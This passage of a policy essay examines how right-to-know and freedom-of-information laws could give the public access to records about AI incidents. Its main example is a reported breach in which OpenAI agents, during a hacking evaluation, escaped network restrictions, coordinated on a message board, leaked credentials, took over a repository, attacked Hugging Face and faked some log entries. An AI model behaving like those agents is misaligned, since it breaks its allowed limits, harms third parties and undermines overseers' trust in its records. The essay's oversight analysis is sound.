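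Compliance has been poor. BEUC (2011), the European consumers' organisation, wrote that several studies had found "severe shortcomings" in the right. In a later test, suppliers answered 32% of 334 requests about products suspected of containing listed substances. AskREACH (2021), an EU-funded project, tested retailers and found that 85% confirmed a request, usually by an automatic message. The rest did not react, even in some cases where the product contained a listed substance above the limit. Of 100 confirmed requests, retailers answered 56 in some way. They took between one and 63 days, so some missed the legal deadline. The response rate was 82% for groceries and 17% for bicycles.

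These rates don't transfer directly to AI. A bicycle shop may never have heard of Article 33 and has to ask its suppliers what a saddle contains, while a frontier developer has lawyers and holds the records itself. The developer would probably reply more often, but its lawyers might make the replies less informative. The difference between the sectors is still a reason not to assume that a duty produces answers.

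Under REACH, a supplier has to answer a consumer only if the product contains a listed substance above the limit. A consumer who hears nothing can't tell whether the product is under the limit or the shop ignored the email. If a law required AI developers to answer only when an incident had occurred, silence would be just as ambiguous, so developers should also have to say when no incident has occurred.

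Apps have made the REACH right easier to use. AskREACH produced a smartphone app that let shoppers scan a barcode and send a request. The German environmental group BUND built another, ToxFox, which puts suppliers' answers in a public database so that one person's question can help later shoppers. Both ideas could work for AI models, since a form could list them by name and version number.

South Africa's law covers the widest range of subjects because it is not limited to the environment, chemicals or working conditions. The requester must need the record to exercise or protect a right, which the courts have interpreted to mean that the record is reasonably required. In *Unitas Hospital v Van Wyk* (2006), the Supreme Court of Appeal refused a widow access to a private hospital's internal report on its nursing. The majority held that she did not reasonably require the report before suing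 over her husband's death.

An environmental group, the Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, did better in 2014. It had asked the steelmaker ArcelorMittal for its master plan for dealing with pollution at its Vanderbijlpark works, and for records about a waste site. The company objected, among other things, that the group was setting itself up as a parallel regulator. The same court ordered the company to hand over the documents, and accepted that the group could rely on the constitutional right to a healthy environment and on the public's role in protecting it. The company had its own duty to answer, even though there was a state regulator.

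People asking about AI would find it harder to name the right at stake. A customer whose data an agent had copied could cite the right to privacy, but a researcher comparing near misses at several companies might have no right to cite. A developer based in California could also dispute whether South African law applied to its logs. Norway's tax condition raises the same difficulty, since a company can sell subscriptions in a country without being liable for tax there. Requests to a regulator would avoid this problem, because its files are held in the country whose law applies.

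### Asking the regulator instead

Where a developer must report incidents, an indirect way to get information is to ask the authority that received the reports. The three American state laws prevent this. In the EU it is at least partly possible, because Regulation 1049/2001 gives a right of access to documents held by the EU institutions. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the regulation covers its files, including documents that companies have sent to it.

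Any EU citizen, and any person or company based in the EU, can apply for access, and the Commission's own rules have long extended it to people elsewhere. Applicants do not have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. Applicants who are refused can ask the Commission to reconsider and, if refused again, go to the EU's General Court. The exceptions cover public security, companies' commercial interests, and inspections and investigations, though the last two do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

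Two lines of court decisions point to different results for AI. In *EnBW* (2014) the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume, without examining each document, that opening its file on a price-fixing cartel would harm commercial interests and the purpose of its investigations. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020) it upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release, with limited redactions, a clinical study report that a drug company had submitted to get a medicine approved. The agency did not have to presume that such a report was confidential, and the company had to show specifically how disclosure would harm it.

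A developer's routine report of a serious incident looks more like the clinical study report, since the company files it under a standing duty to show that its product is safe. The Commission's investigation files on OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the cartel file, and they probably contain the most informative records. The AI Act complicates both comparisons because Article 78 requires the Commission to keep what it obtains confidential. A court would have to decide how that confidentiality duty fits with the general right of access.

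Public access could also depend on whether the company was legally required to supply the information. The Aarhus Convention lets an authority refuse a request to protect someone who supplied information without a legal obligation and does not consent to its release. If an AI law copied that rule, the public could lose access to the incidents that companies reported voluntarily. Every report under the US federal practices would be at risk, because those practices are entirely voluntary. Mandatory reports would not qualify for this protection, which gives legislators one more reason to require reporting rather than rely on voluntary schemes.

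Some public bodies hold their own records of how models behave. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act applies to it. In its own evaluation, the institute found 19 cases in which models had gone beyond the scope of a test, and it reported them to OpenAI. A requester could ask for those results without relying on the developer's account, although the institute could refuse on security or confidentiality grounds.

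KPMG reported that Norway's public records law applies to companies' exchanges with the consumer authority, including when they seek its guidance, and that some companies saw this as a security and privacy problem. A public records request to an AI regulator could likewise reveal letters and questions that a developer would not have included in a formal report.

### The objection that disclosure is compelled speech

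In the United States, a developer could challenge a duty to answer the public under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The leading case on AI is a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It lists 12 topics for the summary, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and when the developer collected it. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

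*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments. xAI contends that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its model Grok, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property. It says that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answers that the training data summaries are factual product information, that they need only be general, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

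The result may depend on how strictly the courts examine the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards. Courts usually start with strict scrutiny for laws that dictate what someone must say, and few laws survive it. For commercial speech, courts often use the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial government interest and demand no more than necessary. Under the most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, the government may require disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

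On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has seldom used the more lenient test outside misleading advertising. He doubted xAI's suggestion that no consumer could use the summaries, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once the court had more evidence.

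xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state's reply in July called the disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its supporting brief, argues that laws which help accurate product information to circulate deserve a relaxed standard of review. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined another brief on California's side.

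The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The proceedings before Bernal are on hold, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a ruling may leave the main constitutional question open.

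Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions suggest which questions a state could safely let the public ask. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation, and another that made online services report on risks to children. It upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and to tie the disclosures to a product. On that advice, a state could require OpenAI to give the date it discovered a breach, but would have a weaker legal case for requiring the company to say how dangerous the model was.

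A request right would be harder to defend than AB 2013 for two reasons. First, Bernal's reasoning depended on people comparing models they could use, but the prototype in the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. A state would have to argue that customers care how a company controls all its models, including those it keeps to itself. Second, AB 2013 has a list of topics, while under a request right members of the public would choose the questions. That would make Forrest's question about limits harder to answer, though a state could reduce the risk by fixing in advance what people may ask.

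This objection is weaker against the regulator route, because an agency that releases its own files is not making the company say anything to the public. It still has some force, because the developer has to write the report, and the Ninth Circuit has ruled against reporting duties before. Sokhansanj and Arnold name SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that could face similar challenges.

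### How the two routes compare

A developer knows the most about its models but also has the strongest reason to present them well. If someone had asked OpenAI about the breach in July, the answer might have been as flattering as the company's announcement. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A right to query developers would need a similar rule for their answers, and that rule would have to cover misleading omissions.

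Regulators have less reason to flatter a company, but they often depend on its account. If OpenAI had filed a report with California in July, Cal OES could have passed on only what the company believed at the time or chose to include. Officials may also protect their own decisions, and anyone who asked why the breach had not met California's threshold would have been asking the office that made that judgment.

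Expertise varies more between regulators than between developers. The AI Office and the UK's institute employ people who can read a model's logs and notice what is missing. An emergency management agency may have to rely on the developer's account. Sending questions through officials who lack this expertise adds delay and little scrutiny.

Companies pay for answering queries if the duty falls on developers, and taxpayers pay if it falls on the regulator. Evidence from Norway suggests that a company's own customers may generate more paperwork than the public does, and frontier developers can afford a few staff to handle requests. A regulator with a small budget would have to divide its time between answering questions and supervising developers. But it would save everyone some work on questions about the whole industry. Without a regulator to ask, someone who wanted to know how many developers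 reported an escape from a test environment last year would have to write to every company and get a reply from each.

The routes can also work together, with the developer answering first and a regulator with access to the logs checking the answer if the requester disputes it. The regulator would not have to handle every question, and the developer would know that its answer could be compared with the records. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling created a similar check on claims of trade secrecy.

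A legislator who could let people query only the developer or only the regulator would have to consider which incidents the regulator learns about. California received no report of the Hugging Face breach, and near misses fall outside most reporting duties. A request to the state about those events would have produced nothing, even if all its files were open, and only the developer could have answered.

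## What a request can obtain

A person who queries a developer or a regulator can obtain only information that the law covers and that somebody has on file. Most freedom of information laws give access to existing records. People who ask about an AI incident often want to know why the model behaved as it did, and there may be no record that explains this.

### Records and explanations

A right to records covers information already written down or stored, while a right to an explanation obliges a company or authority to work out an answer and write it. The US Freedom of Information Act gives only a right to records. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not compel agencies to write opinions they would not otherwise have to write. The GDPR gives some people a right to an explanation, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling on credit scoring confirmed.

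Explaining why an AI agent misbehaved takes far more work than explaining a credit score. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and scan the training data for similar events. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

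Even a narrower inquiry is expensive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that METR and Redwood's work on the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of free computing credits, in addition to six days at OpenAI's offices. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) long, so the three researchers had AI agents do much of the reading. A member of the public who obtained the same transcripts would not have had the means to interpret them.

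The transcripts include the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. These show a requester how an agent arrived at an action, but not why its training produced a model inclined to reason that way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes causes in the system itself, such as its training data, from causes in its surroundings, such as malicious instructions, and from errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. Activity logs are likely to reveal more about an agent's surroundings and reasoning than about its training.

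Legislators can narrow the gap by requiring developers to write explanations down. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what signatories to the EU's code of practice must report after a serious incident, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root-cause analysis. They must update the report every four weeks and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. A request could then cover the written analysis. The "short and plain statement" that California requires would give a requester much less.

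### Held by or for

The Aarhus Convention lets an authority refuse a request for information that it does not hold. Under the EU directive that implements the treaty, an authority must also provide information that someone else holds for it, such as pollution readings that a contractor stores. An AI law would need the same rule, since developers rent cloud servers and commission outside firms to test their models. Otherwise a developer could avoid disclosing a record by leaving it with a supplier.

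The rule is less useful to people who ask a regulator. A developer stores its logs for its own purposes, so it does not hold them for the regulator, even if the regulator can demand them. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), which concerned a diabetes study that private researchers had carried out with federal money. The government had a right to see the raw data but had never exercised it, and the Court held that the data were not agency records. On that reasoning, an American regulator that inspected a developer's logs without taking copies would probably have only its own notes to disclose.

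Laws also differ in whether people can request information or only documents. Hafen notes that, in practice, requesters often have to ask for a document that contains what they want to know. British law gives a right to recorded information, so a requester can ask a question, and the authority must answer if its records contain the answer and no exemption applies. That approach suits AI better, because outsiders seldom know what documents a developer has.

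A company could still avoid a question by replying that no record exists. The European Commission did this when a *New York Times* journalist asked for text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer about Covid-19 vaccines. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not credibly explained why it did not have the messages. Staff at AI companies also discuss incidents in chat messages, and a similar rule would require a developer to explain how it had searched for them.

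A figure may also be easy to calculate even though nobody has done so. In *Typke v Commission* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice treated information that officials can extract with a database's ordinary search tools as an existing document. If the extraction takes a substantial investment, the result is a new document, which the Commission need not create. On this test, the number of times a monitoring tool stopped an agent last month would probably be an existing document, but the number of times agents tried to deceive their operators would not be if somebody had to review thousands of transcripts to count them.

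### The records a developer holds

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists sources that a company's own auditors could use, including safety policies, organisation charts, staff interviews, code and logs. Six kinds of record matter most for questions about incidents and model behaviour.

| Record | What a requester could learn | Other people's data it may contain |
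|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | What a model did in a test, and with which safeguards | Usually little, though an outside organisation may own the test questions |
| Incident reports | What the developer told a government, and when | Names of staff and of affected people or companies |
| Root-cause analyses | What the developer thinks went wrong and plans to change | Names of staff and details of suppliers' weaknesses |
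| Agent logs | The actions an agent took, often with its reasoning | Anything the agent read or copied, including passwords and private files |
| User conversations | How a model behaved with customers | Almost always personal data, some of it sensitive |
| Monitoring statistics | How often the developer's tools flagged or blocked something | None, unless a number is small enough to identify someone |

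Agent logs can be as sensitive as conversations. OpenAI reported that in the July attack, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the agents' message board, and that agents also downloaded four private code repositories. A developer would have to remove such material before releasing the logs, which could take longer than answering the requester's question directly.

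Monitoring statistics are much easier to release. Anthropic could have used them to answer Greg Casar's question about how often its models had left their containers, if it kept count.

Outsiders' work for a developer can also produce records worth requesting. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. A requester could ask for the private report, which OpenAI could provide without searching its logs.

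### Sorting the experts' questions

Arnold and Llerena collected the questions outside experts asked in the days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. Four of them were what safeguards were in place, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether similar events had happened before, and how quickly it alerted those affected. The table sorts what OpenAI would have needed in order to answer each one under a request right.

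| Question | Existing record | New analysis | Likely exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Settings for each test run | Whether the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack | Details of defences still in use |
| Detection time | Alerts and responders' notes | Why staff missed the significance of earlier alerts | Legal advice; monitoring rules that an attacker could evade |
| Earlier similar events | Reports of events that staff had noticed | A search of the logs for events that nobody had noticed | Weaknesses that nobody has yet fixed |
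| Notice to those affected | Dated messages to Hugging Face and others | A search for affected people OpenAI had not yet identified | Names of account holders |

A useful reply about safeguards would list each one, state whether it was on for each model, and keep those facts separate from the company's opinion of whether the safeguards would have stopped the attack. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had run without the system prompts (standing instructions), automatic review and safeguards against hacking that it uses in its public products. It concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that one of these measures, the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, would have prevented many of the agents' actions, but they did not investigate the question.

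A useful reply about detection time would list every alert connected with the evaluation, with its time, what responders found and what they decided. Giving only the date of 19 July would be accurate but misleading. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software repository. OpenAI took that system offline, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, the day before the main attack began.

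The reasons behind those decisions might be harder to obtain, even if somebody has written them down. OpenAI's response involved outside lawyers and experts hired to assist those lawyers, including the security company CrowdStrike. A developer could argue that legal privilege protects the analysis such experts produce.

The question about earlier events needs the most new work, because somebody has to decide what counts as similar and then search for it. In July, OpenAI's staff could have reported the repository compromise from existing files but might have missed what happened in May. By 26 May, agents had set up a message board and reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed some of this. Yet in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication.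 *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. A useful reply would give the period and systems searched, the criteria used, and a line on each event. Without those details, the person asking could not tell whether "none" meant that staff had found nothing or had not looked.

Questions about who was notified are the easiest to answer from existing records. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the repository software, about a vulnerability. On 20 July, it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible for the breach. A useful reply would give the date and content of each notice and the number of affected parties that OpenAI had not yet reached. It could leave out names, as OpenAI did when it referred to one affected company as "Organization 1".

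### What developers have to keep

A right that covers only existing records is of little use if the developer deleted the relevant ones or never made them. GovAI recommends that incident laws specify the data that frontier developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. Without attribution, a victim may not know whom to ask, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

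The evidence available to the investigation of the breach was incomplete. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the compromised repository with a fresh copy, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, erased the messages that agents had left there. The researchers saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the gap contained no critical steps. OpenAI reported that it had preserved the old system's storage, so the messages might survive there, but a requester would have to know about the preserved storage to ask for it.

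The researchers did not get complete records. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, and OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct the times with the computing power and time available. The researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, apparently in part because the system had reset the agent's workspace.

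Companies that sign the EU's code must keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute. That would help someone who asked about the breach in 2029. But if the duty to keep records starts only when staff identify a serious incident, records of early warnings may already be gone. OpenAI did not connect the May messages with an attack on another company until late July at the earliest, and by then a developer with a short retention period could have deleted them.

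A better rule would require developers to keep records of all agent runs by frontier models for a fixed period, perhaps a year, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The records would include the settings, a timestamped list of actions, any alerts with the responders' decisions, and the model version. If an incident came to light, the developer would have to keep the relevant records for longer. User conversations need a shorter limit, because storing them exposes people who have nothing to do with an incident. A developer could keep flagged extracts and statistics instead.

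British law makes it an offence for a public authority or its staff to destroy a record in order to prevent its disclosure to someone who has requested it. An AI law could include a similar offence, but that would protect records only after a request had arrived.

### How far a requester can trust the answer

A developer can mislead people with genuine records by choosing which ones to create or release. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Two models can be almost equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. A company facing a complaint could therefore train many plausible models and present one that supports its decision, or edit a finished model's parameters to change one person's result. The paper calls the first soft manipulation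 and the second hard manipulation.

Researchers tested soft manipulation by training more than 2,000 models on each of four datasets and comparing them with a reference model. Among models whose error score was within 1% of the reference model's, at least one reversed the decision for 12.8% of applicants in a credit dataset and 38.4% of defendants in a dataset on reoffending. The shares fell to 9.3% and 22.9% when the models also had to pass other checks of accuracy and fairness.

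According to the paper, an auditor cannot detect either method from documentation, outputs or queries to the model. Training data and code would expose edited parameters. To catch a company that had picked the most convenient of many models, the auditor would also need a model-selection plan that the company had registered in advance. Chou and colleagues reviewed the rules in ten fields, including credit scoring, hiring and forensic DNA analysis, and found no requirement to register such a plan.

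These experiments used much simpler systems than a frontier model, and the paper assumes that companies avoid outright fabrication, but the lesson about selection still applies. A developer could run an evaluation ten times with different prompts and release only the safest-looking result. A requester could guard against this by asking how many times the developer ran the evaluation, what it planned beforehand and which version of the model it tested. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of their models so that people can settle disputes using the version that was in use at the time.

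Developers can also choose whether to report evaluation results from before or after they add safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that reporting only one set can mislead. Results without safeguards show what someone could do with a stolen or manipulated model, while results with them show whether the protections work. They criticised Meta's one-sentence disclosure that Llama 3.1 gave malicious actors no meaningful help with weapons, partly because it did not indicate whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. A useful reply about an evaluation would include both sets of results.

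Raw logs leave less room for selection, but they can contain false entries. Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents had faked some of the recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out that agents had altered other logs afterwards. They also relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

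Records that somebody else holds provide a better check on a developer's answers. OpenAI connected its models to the breach partly because credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. A requester who could question both companies could make a similar comparison.

### A definition of AI safety information

The Aarhus Convention defines environmental information broadly. In Hafen's summary, the definition covers information in any material form about the state of air, water, soil and living things, the substances and noise that affect them, and policies, agreements and plans that are likely to affect them. It also covers human health and safety where the environment affects them. But Hafen finds that authorities often wrongly classify information as not environmental and then apply weaker disclosure rules. An AI developer could similarly misclassify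 a worrying test result as product performance information.

A definition for AI could follow the treaty by covering the causes of harm and the measures against it as well as the harm itself. AI safety information would be any recorded information, in any form, that a developer holds or another person holds for it, about:

- a model's behaviour, whether or not the developer has released the model, if that behaviour did harm or could foreseeably have done so
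- a model's attempts to get round a restriction, whether or not they succeeded
- evaluations of a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour, including the settings, the number of runs and any plan written beforehand
- measures to prevent, detect or respond to any of these, including decisions not to act
- effects on people and organisations, and what the developer told them.

The information available on request would include figures that the developer can extract from its records with ordinary search tools. The developer could withhold information covered by an exemption.

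A minor event on 8 May falls near the lower limit of this definition. During training, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it could not reach, and it tried unsuccessfully to break through the network restrictions to get them. A definition limited to incidents and near misses would probably exclude this event, because few people would have foreseen harm from an agent trying to complete a spreadsheet. The clause on restrictions includes it, and it was an early sign of the behaviour behind the July attack. However, a large developer may have thousands of such attempts on file, so a request for all of them might reasonably produce a count and a sample.

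Theft from a developer is a harder case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, and focuses on harms to safety and rights that the systems cause. The definition above would likewise exclude a hacker's theft of customers' billing details, which data protection law already covers. The theft of a model's weights is less clear. The model has not misbehaved, but the thief can run it without its safeguards, so a requester could argue that the developer's protection of the weights is a measure to prevent harm. Legislators could remove the doubt by naming the theft of weights in the definition, as California, New York and Illinois do in their definitions of a critical safety incident.

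## Commercial confidentiality and security as grounds for refusal

AI developers will probably refuse requests most often on the grounds that an answer would expose commercial secrets or help an attacker. Either claim can be true, but a company could make one or the other about almost any record of an AI incident, so what it has to prove matters a great deal.

### Testing a refusal

British freedom of information law sets out the steps clearly. Suppose someone asked the UK's AI Security Institute for its records of the 19 cases in which models went beyond the scope of its hacking evaluation, and the institute wanted to protect OpenAI's business. It would have to do the following:

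1. Name an exemption that covers the records, such as the one for commercial interests in section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act.
2. Show that disclosure would harm those interests, or would be likely to. In *Hogan* (2006), a tribunal held that an authority must identify the interest, explain how disclosure would damage it, and show that the risk is real.
3. Weigh the public interest in withholding the records against the public interest in disclosing them. If the two are equal, the institute must disclose.
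4. Consider whether it can release part of the records with the harmful passages removed.

Article 4(4) of the Aarhus Convention (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office text) allows public authorities to refuse a request for environmental information only if disclosure "would adversely affect" a listed interest, such as public security or commercial confidentiality. Authorities must interpret these grounds narrowly and take account of the public interest in disclosure. They must also release whatever they can separate from the exempt material and give reasons for withholding the rest.

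Officials often refuse requests without weighing the harm of disclosure against the public interest. In a case collected by Schneider and Andrusevych, the Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee explained that some harm is not enough to justify a refusal, and that the authority has to disclose if the harm is relatively small and the public interest significant. Slovakia's nuclear law required officials to consider the public interest in withholding information, whereas the treaty requires them to consider the public interest in disclosing it. Swedish law referred only to the information's environmental significance, and the Committee pointed out that the public also has an interest in holding decision-makers to account.

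The Swedish case is useful for AI. Knowing when OpenAI's staff first saw a warning shows a lot about how the company handled it, but little about how dangerous the model was. An AI law that valued information only for its relevance to safety would give too little weight to such facts.

The Committee has also found that letters between an authority and a permit holder are not "internal communications", even if both sides agreed to keep them confidential. By the same reasoning, the EU's AI Office could not withhold its letters to a developer merely by calling them internal.

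Established rules do not guarantee careful decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application* (2026) reports a finding of maladministration against the Commission for withholding documents about a mining project's application. In another case, about an EU research project on mineral exploration, the Ombudsman closed the inquiry but reminded the Commission to interpret exceptions narrowly when a request concerns the environment.

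### Harm tests and class exemptions

The British steps include a harm test, which requires an authority to show what harm disclosing the particular information would cause. A class exemption, like the ones for incident reports in California, New York and Illinois, removes that step. Class exemptions are easy to apply, and a company can predict before filing what will stay secret. However, they don't require anyone to check whether the information is still worth keeping secret.

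The bodies that interpret environmental law have mostly rejected blanket exemptions for confidential information. Slovakia's nuclear regulator had listed types of information that officials could never release, including some about radioactive waste. The Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee found that declaring whole categories unconditionally confidential breached the treaty. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar view of the EU directive on environmental information in *Stichting Natuur en Milieu* (C-266/09), a Dutch dispute over pesticide residues. It held that authorities must weigh the interests in each case, though legislators may set criteria to guide them. An AI law could likewise list factors to weigh, such as whether a developer has fixed the weakness a report describes.

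Even where a law does not exempt whole classes of documents, the standard of proof can decide the outcome. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (C-175/18 P), the drug company PTC failed to keep an entire clinical study report secret. The European Medicines Agency had removed some details, such as how PTC measured the drug in patients' blood. To keep more of the report secret, the Court of Justice required PTC to identify the passages whose release would harm it and show that the risk was reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical.

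The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps every year. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and since 1974 courts had usually asked whether disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm". The trial judge found that it would not and ordered the release. The Supreme Court dropped the harm requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, would have required proof of genuine harm.

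Congress had added a separate harm requirement to the Act in 2016, but it came too late to apply to the newspaper's request. Agencies may now withhold records only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Courts have disagreed about how much this requires under Exemption 4.

| Rule on commercial information | Must someone show harm? | Does the public interest count? |
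|---|---|---|
| Aarhus Convention, Article 4(4)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | Yes, but the Commission may presume harm for some files, such as cartel investigations | Yes |
| UK Freedom of Information Act, section 43 | Yes, except for trade secrets | Yes |
| US Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | Possibly, under the 2016 amendment | No |
| California's SB 53, incident reports | No | No |

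Suppose a regulator held the logs of a model that had attacked another company. Under the approach in *PTC Therapeutics*, the developer would have to go through the logs and identify what a rival could exploit. Under *Argus Leader*, a more secretive developer would have an easier case, because it would mainly have to show that it never publishes its logs, which is true of every leading developer.

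The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information only if it is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights and training methods would usually qualify. The fact that a model broke into someone's server probably would not, since secrecy would only spare the company embarrassment. Before *Argus Leader*, American courts applying Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act similarly did not treat bad publicity as competitive harm.

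### The emissions rule

Article 4(4)(d) of the Aarhus Convention lets authorities withhold commercial and industrial information when the law protects its confidentiality for a legitimate economic reason, but they must still disclose "information on emissions which is relevant for the protection of the environment". An authority therefore cannot withhold a factory's discharge figures on this ground, even if they would help a rival estimate the factory's output.

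Under Directive 2003/4/EC, national authorities cannot use commercial confidentiality, personal data or the wishes of someone who supplied the information voluntarily to refuse a request for information on emissions. They can still refuse on grounds of public security, the course of justice or intellectual property. For the EU's own institutions, Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains that the public interest in disclosing emissions information overrides other interests, notably commercial ones.

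In three cases about pesticides, the EU courts clarified what counts as information on emissions. *Bayer CropScience* (C-442/14) began when a Dutch bee-protection foundation asked the national pesticide authority for documents on products containing the insecticide imidacloprid, and Bayer objected to their release. In November 2016 the Court of Justice held that emissions are not limited to those from factories and include pesticides that farmers spray, as long as the release is actual or foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. The public can also see studies of the residues and their effects on the environment, because people need these to check whether the authority assessed the emissions correctly.

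The Court set an outer limit on the same day in *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland* (C-673/13 P). Greenpeace and another group had asked the Commission for documents on the first EU approval of glyphosate, a weedkiller. The Commission withheld details of its impurities and manufacture. The EU's General Court had ordered disclosure of anything linked to emissions "in a sufficiently direct manner", but the Court of Justice found this too broad, since almost any fact about a pesticide has some link to what it releases. The case went back to the General Court, which upheld the refusal in 2018 because the withheld details described the active substance, whereas emissions depend on the product farmers use.

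In *Hautala v EFSA* (T-329/17), four members of the European Parliament asked the European Food Safety Authority for parts of unpublished studies on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The authority argued that the studies measured the substance's inherent hazards and did not concern emissions. The General Court disagreed in March 2019 because farmers were already using glyphosate, its residues were present in the environment, and the public was entitled to information about its effects. The authority therefore could not withhold the requested parts to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests.

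Companies can usually keep a product's recipe secret, but not evidence of what the product releases in use or what those releases do. This rule is valuable because requesters do not have to persuade an official each time that the public interest outweighs confidentiality, and companies know before they sell a product which facts they cannot keep secret.

### The EU's data-centre clause

A current dispute over AI data centres concerns what happens when legislators decide in advance that confidentiality should outweigh disclosure. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member countries to make operators of larger data centres publish information about their energy performance, except where the law protects it as a business secret. Operators also send annual figures to an EU database, covering each site's total energy use, water use, waste heat, renewable power, location, floor area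 and data traffic.

Article 5(5) of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It classes all of this as commercial information under the EU's two main laws on access to documents and environmental information. The public receives only totals and other aggregated figures for each country and for the EU. Stanciuc's *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (2026) puts the 2025 totals at 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as Croatia uses, and more than 8 million cubic metres of water.

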